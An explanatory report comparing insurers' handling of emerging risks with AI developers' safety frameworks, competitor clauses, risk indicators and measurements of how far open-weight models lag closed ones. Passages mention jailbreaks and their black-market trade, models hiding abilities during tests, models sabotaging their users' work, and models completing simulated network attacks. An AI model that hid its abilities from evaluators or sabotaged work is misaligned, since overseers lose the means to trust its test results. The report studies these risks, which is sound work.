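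Under Lloyd's 2026 rules, a syndicate's estimated loss in a compulsory scenario, before reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves), can't exceed 80 percent of its required capital plus its planned profit. After reinsurance, the cap is 30 percent.

$$\text{gross loss} \le 0.8\,(C + P), \qquad \text{net loss} \le 0.3\,(C + P)$$

For example, a syndicate with required capital $C$ of £200 million and planned profit $P$ of £20 million has caps of £176 million gross and £66 million net. If it estimates that the cyber event would cost it £160 million in claims and that reinsurers would pay back £80 million, its gross loss is within the cap, but its net loss of £80 million is £14 million over. The syndicate must then buy more reinsurance or sell less cyber cover. Syndicates report these figures twice a year and must tell Lloyd's beforehand if they expect to exceed a cap.

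The underwriters needed only a description of the cyber event, a list of their policies and a view on which ones would pay. They didn't have to estimate how likely the event was, so the method is well suited to risks without a loss history. However, the caps are the same for an event that might happen every 20 years as for one that might happen every 2,000, so a syndicate could hold too much capital against one and too little against the other. The estimates also depend on how the underwriters interpret their own policies, and courts may interpret them differently.

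The caps don't apply to the two events that each syndicate defines for itself. One reason for the exemption is that a cap would give syndicates an incentive to define milder events. But new kinds of hazard are most likely to appear in these two events, so the most novel risks are reported without a limit. Lloyd's is tightening the reporting slightly for 2027 by asking for a written description of both events.

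### Do the experts follow the news?

To choose which hazards to track or build scenarios for, insurers often start by asking experts. The Society of Actuaries and the Casualty Actuarial Society, which represent people who calculate insurance risks, have run a survey of emerging risks for 19 years. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports that more than 350 people answered in January 2026, choosing from 17 listed risks or adding their own.

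Among the 100 or so senior executives and advisers in the sample, the top choices for 2026 were volatile financial markets (25 percent), shifts in trade and globalisation (19 percent) and extreme weather (14 percent). The answers depended heavily on where people worked. Extreme weather came first among property and casualty insurers, while nobody at a life insurer chose any environmental risk. Among consultants, 35 percent chose harm from artificial intelligence, but that appears to be six of 17 people. Anyone using such a ranking to set priorities needs to know who answered.

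The answers also seem to follow events. Bean and Hall write that comparing years helps to separate lasting shifts from "temporary spikes in concern". In a larger survey of businesses, Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026), artificial intelligence jumped from tenth place to second in one year. That isn't necessarily a bias, because the technology and its use had changed. The fall of climate risks in the actuaries' ranking is harder to defend. Bean and Hall suggest that insurers now measure these risks well enough to treat them as ordinary ones, which is plausible for storms. But attention may instead have moved to tariffs and chatbots, and the survey can't distinguish the two explanations.

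Infectious disease is a clearer example, because its ranking rose and fell while the underlying danger changed little. The World Economic Forum asks experts every year to rate global threats for its *Global Risks Report*. In the 2015 edition, published while Ebola was killing thousands of people in West Africa, the spread of infectious diseases ranked second by impact. A year later it had dropped out of the top five. In January 2020, with the new coronavirus already spreading in Wuhan, it ranked tenth by impact and wasn't among the ten most likely risks. In 2021 it ranked first by impact.

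Risk managers know about this tendency. FERMA (2025), the European federation of their associations, blames short-term thinking and bias when firms overlook emerging risks. The focus on the near term may even be growing. ORX, an association that collects data on operational risk, surveyed more than 45 banks, insurers and asset managers and found them shifting their attention to the next six to 12 months. Scanning only that far ahead is closer to ordinary risk management.

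### What the pandemic tested

Insurers had identified pandemics as a risk years before 2020. Swiss Re had a model of pandemic influenza and published a theme called "Rising pandemic risk" in 2015. Its 2017 report included underestimated infectious diseases among its longer-term risks, according to Insurance Journal (2017). In May 2019, the CRO Forum's radar listed "Pandemics" as a separate risk.

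Being on a list didn't mean much, though. Between 2015 and 2018 Swiss Re picked out 28 themes that mattered for life and health insurance, including pandemic risk, LED lights, tattoos and artificial turf. A manager with time to act on two or three had little basis for choosing the right ones. The radar had the same problem, since it listed pandemics alongside nanotechnology, obesity and genetically modified organisms.

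Insurers' preparations for a pandemic varied by line of business. Life insurers were the best prepared because their actuaries had data from past epidemics. The Solvency II standard formula already required capital for an extra 1.5 deaths per 1,000 insured people in a year. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, many American property insurers added a virus exclusion to their commercial policies, and most American courts upheld it when businesses claimed for losses from the 2020 closures.

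Some British insurers had sold policies that paid out if disease forced a business to close, but had apparently not considered a national lockdown. They argued that the policies didn't cover one, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely for the policyholders. Independent Agent's *Emerging Risks Mean New Risk Exposures and Insurance Solutions* describes claims in the United States for lost business and for workers' compensation that were still in litigation or open for further medical payments after the lockdowns ended.

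These insurers had much the same warnings, so better scanning probably would not have helped the ones that fared badly. The insurers that coped had changed their policy wording. SARS helped, because it gave American insurers a recent scare and a reason to add exclusions that customers would rather not have. Where the people who wrote the policies had no such scare, insurers discussed pandemics in their annual reports but left the wording unchanged.

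Even with asbestos, part of the problem was inaction. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the American insurer Prudential, wrote that life insurers generally turned asbestos workers away. For decades afterward, liability insurers went on covering the companies that employed those workers. What life insurers knew didn't reach the liability insurers who needed it, a problem that an internal website like SONAR might solve.

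Insurers sometimes fail to notice a risk. When floods covered much of central Thailand in 2011, they knew that rivers flood, but many hadn't tracked how many of their clients' factories and suppliers stood on the same plain. They can also notice a risk but misjudge its size. In 2013 the American aviation regulator expected about 7,500 small drones in the country's airspace within five years. By 2023, Swiss Re reports, there were 361,000 commercial registrations and 1.76 million recreational ones.

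More scanning can help with gaps like the Thai one, but it does little for a firm that already has the warning in a report. Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, tried a different approach in May 2026. Over three weeks it sent insurers a series of simulated shocks, including a global market slump and a cyber attack that disrupted manufacturers, and watched how they responded. The market's trade association, the LMA, describes the exercise as a "fire drill" that tested firms' readiness to act rather than their models. It covers the days after a shock, when managers can still buy reinsurance or stop selling a product, but they have to rewrite policies before the shock happens.

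## What do AI developers already do about risks they do not control?

Insurers coped best with the pandemic where they had already rewritten their policies. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is the safety framework that most of them publish, which mainly covers the developer's own models. These frameworks address outside conditions mainly by comparing the developer with its rivals, and several companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival's are worse. None of the frameworks described below gives an outside measure a threshold, a responsible person and a set response, as a bank can with unemployment.

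### Anthropic's competitor scenarios

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The exceptions to this commitment grew, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues showed in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures.

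In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Williams and Freund, in the GovAI commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the rewrite as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't keep up, but it now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

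An appendix to the policy sets out three scenarios involving competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or loses its lead |
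| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

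The appendix has no numbers. Anthropic doesn't define how many months make a significant lead or what counts as clear evidence, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The table also has a gap, because neither commitment to delay applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case but doesn't promise to.

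A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is advancing at twice the normal pace and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on the models it expects to build, and doesn't think its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, crosses the threshold by itself. The first half of the lead scenario may therefore already be true, but the second half depends on how far behind competitors are, which the policy provides no way to measure.

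Anthropic also controls the definition of the threshold. It clarified in July that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research while other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the clarification, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. When a measure is this close to its limit, a small change in method can decide the result, as the deposit assumption did at Silicon Valley Bank. Anthropic's board must approve each change to the policy and the company must publish it, whereas a European bank needs its supervisor's agreement to recalibrate a recovery indicator.

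### When Anthropic argues from marginal risk

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models as a whole. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints board members.

The procedure is stricter if the company relies on marginal risk, the risk its models add given the other AI systems that already exist. If Anthropic decides that AI is imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, the report must also cover four things:

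1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
2. how that comparison affected its risk assessment
3. the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing them further
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This requirement resembles a bank's escalation rule, except that the company's own reasoning triggers it. An outside event, such as a rival's reckless release, would trigger it only if Anthropic used that event to justify its own conduct.

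In the first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company judged both the marginal risk of each threat and the absolute risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The two judgements were the same, so the comparison with rivals did not affect the conclusions. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for instance, both risks were "very low but not negligible".

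The same report included a caveat about another outside factor. Anthropic may help less careful developers catch up by building powerful models. Those developers can train their own models on Claude's answers (a practice called distillation), learn from leaks, or attract investors because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. Anthropic thought this effect was too hard to quantify and left it out of its risk ratings.

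Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed its use of both absolute and marginal risk. He also predicted that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to honor thresholds even then, because an advance commitment means little if they don't.

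### What other developers and the EU code allow

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system that reaches "High" or "Critical" capability, the two danger levels in the framework, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

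1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is the most useful because it sets a floor. If every developer obeyed it, none could drop to the level of a careless rival. But that rival would still determine the floor, whereas a bank's capital threshold sits above a legal minimum that no competitor can lower. OpenAI also left "comparable" and "meaningfully" undefined.

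Williams and colleagues collected the other companies' clauses as they stood in October 2025.

| Company and date of text | What it compares its model with | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | A lower level of security for its own model |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | The model may not reach the critical threshold |
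| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | The model may count as adding little capability |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The model may count as adding little capability |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the view that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole field applies them.

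Meta's approach is less visible because the comparison is part of the threshold. Meta considers a model critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. If another company's open-weight model can already help someone carry out a large cyberattack, a new Meta model with the same ability is not essential to the attack, so it might never reach the threshold. Meta's safeguards could then weaken as other companies' models improved, without anyone at Meta deciding to weaken them. How the company applies the definition in practice is unclear.

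European rules are stricter on some points. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, although Meta declined. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if people can already download a more capable one, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But according to Williams and colleagues, it's less clear whether a developer may also weaken its other safeguards because a competitor's are weak.

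The Code also requires something like a reverse stress test. In its report on each model, a developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 records such conditions too. For example, a developer might justify light safeguards on a model on the grounds that criminals lack the equipment to use its advice. That justification would fail if cheap equipment came on the market. A list of such conditions would be a good starting point for choosing external indicators, because each one describes a change in the outside world that should make the company reconsider. The company would still have to measure the change and assign someone to watch it.

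### Does one developer's restraint lower the total risk?

The case for competitor clauses starts from a collective action problem. If one developer pauses for a year to improve its safeguards while the others continue, people who want a dangerous model can use a rival's, and the careful developer falls behind. Anthropic argues that the least protective developers would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. In a post about open-weight models, Anthropic applies the same logic to governments, arguing that safety testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

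Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave another reason, according to Williams and Freund. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one would have forced it into very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept. But, writing in March 2026, they also think that by Anthropic's own logic, it should have pushed harder for regulation. By November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was proposing laws that would require independent evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

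Williams and colleagues make the main case against the clauses. They point out that before a developer can safely relax its safeguards, it must correctly judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how the change would affect total risk. Companies struggle to judge capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would know far less about a competitor's model, and commercial pressure might lead it to assume the competitor's safeguards are weak.

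Even with perfect information, the argument holds only for some kinds of risk. If attackers know which model is least protected and can switch to it easily, the total risk depends on that model alone. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a weapon. Company A's safeguards stop 95 percent of them and company B's stop 50 percent. If everyone uses B, 500 succeed whatever A does.

Now suppose that 300 of them know only A's product. B's model helps 350 of the other 700 and A's helps 15 of the 300, for a total of 365. If A relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60 percent, which is still better than B, its model helps 120 people and the total rises 29 percent, to 470. This change would meet OpenAI's condition about staying more protective than the rival, but not its condition about overall risk. Some attackers could also combine two models with different strengths, which would increase the total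 further.

For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a second careless company adds its own victims. The risk of losing control of an AI system also adds up. If each of $n$ developers independently has a probability $p$ of such an event, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, the chance is about 2 percent with two developers and 9.6 percent with ten. Each of the ten can truthfully say that it adds only about one percentage point.

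Anthropic can answer that objection for loss of control, because its argument there doesn't depend on users switching to a rival. Anthropic claims that a careful company near the front of AI development can influence how everyone else builds AI. That may be right, but it is hard to check, and any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors could say the same.

Williams and colleagues also warn that companies can cite each other to justify weaker safeguards. One company may abandon a safeguard and give the rest an excuse to follow at once, or many small relaxations may accumulate unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, has warned of "risk creep". Other industries rarely accept a competitor's lower standards as a justification. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut maintenance because a competitor had more crashes. A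 principle common in European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the comparison pushes standards up. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards also pushes standards up.

Courts may also reject the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure in that mine, but some legal systems would still hold all the operators liable. A developer that installed a safeguard and later removed it could also hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

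The case for the clauses is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse by well-informed people and much weaker for accidents and loss of control. Even for misuse, a developer would need evidence about which models attackers use, and none of the clauses specifically requires that evidence.

In late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks and limited its use by employees because its safeguards weren't good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. Amodei wrote that the company might extend the delay if it was still unsatisfied in January. No competitor clause or outside measure required the delay. Amodei hopes such examples will spread through what he calls a "Race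 to the Top", in which job candidates, and sometimes customers, reward careful companies and other companies copy them. He still considers a general halt infeasible, and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Six weeks is too short to test the collective action argument, which concerns pauses long enough for a company to lose its position.

### How new risks get onto the list

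An insurer such as Swiss Re collects early signals from its staff, sorts them and studies a few. AI developers publish much shorter lists of catastrophic risks and explain less about how they revise them. In February 2026, Anthropic added to its list the risk that a model might sabotage the work of the organization using it. It also split chemical and biological weapons into known and novel kinds, and removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the policy, and suggest that Anthropic may think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats, though he understands the argument for doing so.

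Anthropic's published criteria for choosing threats are large and likely damage, a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies already make possible, and plausibility given history. It gives extra attention to threats that would come with little warning. It prefers a short list so that it can build strong safeguards against a few threats rather than analyse many superficially. This avoids the problem of an insurer with 28 themes and no basis for choosing among them. But the historical test gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or mild in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Insurers, by contrast, scan for hazards with no record of losses. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy, but the policy describes no similar channel for early signs of a new risk.

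The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, came closer to horizon scanning. In it, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version replaced that commitment with criteria for the risks that OpenAI tracks closely. The harm must be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability behind it.

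This last criterion suits a policy built on tests, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model crosses it. But it also excludes emerging risks almost by definition, because they are hard to quantify. OpenAI partly made up for this with a second list of "research categories" for risks that do not yet meet the criteria, such as models that hide their abilities during tests. Like the outer band of an insurer's radar, this list keeps unmeasured risks in view. It contains only risks that someone has already named, though, so it doesn't replace the search for new ones.

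The EU's Code goes further than either company's framework. Signatories must have a structured process for identifying risks beyond the four it specifies, and must gather information from outside their own models, such as incident records, forecasts, expert interviews and studies of what other models can do. The Code doesn't require them to turn any of this into a threshold.

### Proposals for key risk indicators

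SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has proposed a system much closer to banking practice. In a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, its researchers and their co-authors suggested that a developer decide how much risk it will tolerate, then express that limit in pairs of measures. Each pair consists of a key risk indicator and a "key control indicator", which shows how well the safeguards are working. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a set level, or the developer stops.

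Suppose a developer decides that a model that completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks needs safeguards that block 99 percent of malicious requests. If the next model completes 65 percent and its safeguards block only 97 percent, the developer must not release it. The same kind of rule would work with an outside quantity, such as the number of criminal groups known to be using AI to write malware. In its ratings of developers' frameworks, SaferAI gives some credit for indicators that track the external environment, but much more for indicators with clear thresholds.

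The hard part is linking the numbers to the tolerated risk. There is no record of past crises to base this link on, as there is for the credit-to-GDP gap, so the pairs would rest on expert judgement. They would still be useful, because the company would have to write down its judgement before it had a product to release.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published another scheme in July 2025. They analyse each risk in three parts: the deployment environment (where a model operates and what it can reach), the threat source (who or what might cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do). A model that can design a toxin is more dangerous if it controls laboratory equipment, and even more dangerous if a terrorist group is also trying to use it. The scheme also has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red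 lines" for intolerable risk, like the graded levels in a European bank's recovery plan.

Two of the three parts lie at least partly outside the model, so the scheme could accommodate external indicators better than most company frameworks. In its first published tests, the laboratory measured models' capabilities and behavior and found no model over a red line. However, it did not quantify the activity of threat sources, so a change in the outside world would not by itself have moved a model from one zone to another.

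Anthropic has come closest to publishing an external risk indicator. It watches for jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and worries most about those that work for almost any dangerous question and that anyone can find by searching the internet. It predicted that such a jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. If they were available far more often, it expected to notice and to consider burdensome countermeasures. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025, though it had been slower than it hoped to fix those that outside testers reported privately.

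The measure is only partly external, since it depends on Anthropic's safeguards as well as on the people attacking them. The report gives a number and a rough response, but "far more often" is not a threshold, and no one is named who must act. A bank's risk committee would probably ask for a fixed threshold, such as 100 days a year, and the name of the executive who must respond.

Anthropic also watches the black-market price of jailbreaks. It pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and it looks for black markets where people sell them instead. If buyers offered more than Anthropic's reward, people who found jailbreaks would have a reason not to report them, and the company would lose one of its main sources of warning. Like a credit default swap spread, the price could show what well-informed outsiders think of the company's defences. But jailbreak buyers and sellers try to stay hidden, unlike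 those in the swap market, so the company may see few sales or none.

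## Can the spread of open-weight models be measured well enough to act on?

The spread of open-weight models is the easiest of the three outside factors to measure, because companies publish these models for anyone to test, while people who sell jailbreaks try to stay hidden. AI developers have good reason to measure it, since several safety frameworks compare a developer's model with what people could get elsewhere. Also, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, whereas the owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model.

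The usual measure is the open-closed lag, which is how far in time the best open-weight model trails the best closed one on a given test. Published estimates for 2026 range from weeks to about eight months, a difference large enough to change what a developer should do.

### Turning test scores into months

Researchers give both kinds of model the same tests. When an open-weight model reaches some score, they look back for the first day on which a closed model had reached it. If $O(t)$ is the best open-weight score by day $t$ and $C(s)$ is the best closed score by day $s$, then

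$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : C(s) \ge O(t)\}$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a general index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025 and scored 153.5, so by that comparison Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

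Closed models improve in jumps, so a small change in an open model's score can greatly change its measured lag. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and its lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a 1.6-point difference means very little. Averages over several models are more reliable, and in May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

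The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. An investor comparing companies in December would use 93 days, but a developer who wants to know how much warning defenders had should use 64, because anyone could download the model from November 4.

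### A formula borrowed from exams

Most old models never took the hardest new tests, and new models find the old tests trivial, so researchers need a way to put them all on one scale. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who have answered different exam questions. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. In the one-parameter version, model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

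$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. An invented example shows how this puts models that never took the same test on one scale.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | not tested |
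| Middle model | 90% | 30% |
| New model | not tested | 60% |

On the easy benchmark, the odds of success are 4 to 1 for the old model and 9 to 1 for the middle one, or 2.25 times as high. On the hard benchmark, the new model's odds are 3.5 times the middle model's. Multiplying the two, the new model's odds on any task are about 7.9 times the old model's. The formula predicts that it would solve 97 percent of the easy benchmark if somebody bothered to run it. (The example treats all tasks within a benchmark as equally difficult, which CAISI does not.)

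CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the new model is about 360 points ahead of the old one. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gave it a score of 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply a 76 percent chance of success for Opus 4.6 and a 93 percent chance for GPT-5.5.

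CAISI converts the gap in scores between American and Chinese models into months by fitting a straight line through the scores of each country's successive leading models and measuring the horizontal distance between the two lines. In May 2026 that distance was about eight months.

The one-parameter formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. That is a strong assumption for models that are good at mathematics and poor at long tasks. It also fails if the training data included some of the test questions, because the model then solves tasks that should be too hard for it and the calculation overstates its ability.

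### The 2026 measurements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that need specific skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The second is the cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models about four months older on the short tasks. On the main range it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

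CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index by October, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

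| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 1 | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own figures, as CAISI read them | April | DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI | May 29 | Best open-weight models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
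| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| Barry | October 16 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |

Other estimates fall in the same range. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The lag was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

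### What Kimi K3 changed

On July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 immediately beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

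A week after the release, the British and American institutes published two tests of their own in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one, models had to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best closed models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. The other test was a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines.

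| | Browser attacks, overall score | Average steps reached, of 32 | Full network attacks, of 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable closed models | not given | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from the browser test alone, so its margin of error was wider than other models'. Still, a model only weeks behind overall would not normally get zero out of 41 where its rivals get 20. Kimi K3's one complete network attack also means that anyone with the weights and a way into a small, badly defended network can set the model to attack it and occasionally succeed.

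Estimates put Kimi K3 months, rather than weeks, behind closed models in general ability. Raschka estimated that it was 95 days behind when its weights were released. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months, with a minimum of four, and said "the months are denser now" because closed models were improving faster. If so, a four-month lag means a larger difference in ability than it used to. Epoch AI's figures up to May don't show this. The average gap was 7 points over three months in its October 2025 analysis and 8 points over four months in the later one. These numbers are rounded, though, and closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking only in April.

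Kimi K3 therefore cast serious doubt on the old estimate of six to 12 months for general ability, at least on public tests, but much less doubt on the estimates for hacking.

### One model, four answers

DeepSeek V4 best shows why the estimates differ, because three organisations tested it within a few months. DeepSeek's own figures put it two months behind. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind, level with Claude Opus 4.5. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model at hacking at the time. CAISI's overall estimate was eight months.

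Much of the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's assessments comes from who chose the tests. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included tests that it keeps private. On a well-known public set of software repairs, DeepSeek V4 solved 74 percent, Opus 4.6 79 percent and GPT-5.5 81 percent. On CAISI's private software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44, 60 and 78 percent. A developer can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and can leave tests it did badly on out of its announcement. Moonshot was more open in its choices for Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

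Some tests have also become too easy. All four models in CAISI's May comparison scored between 90 and 100 percent on three mathematics contests. DeepSeek V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on each, so judged on the contests alone, it did not lag behind that model.

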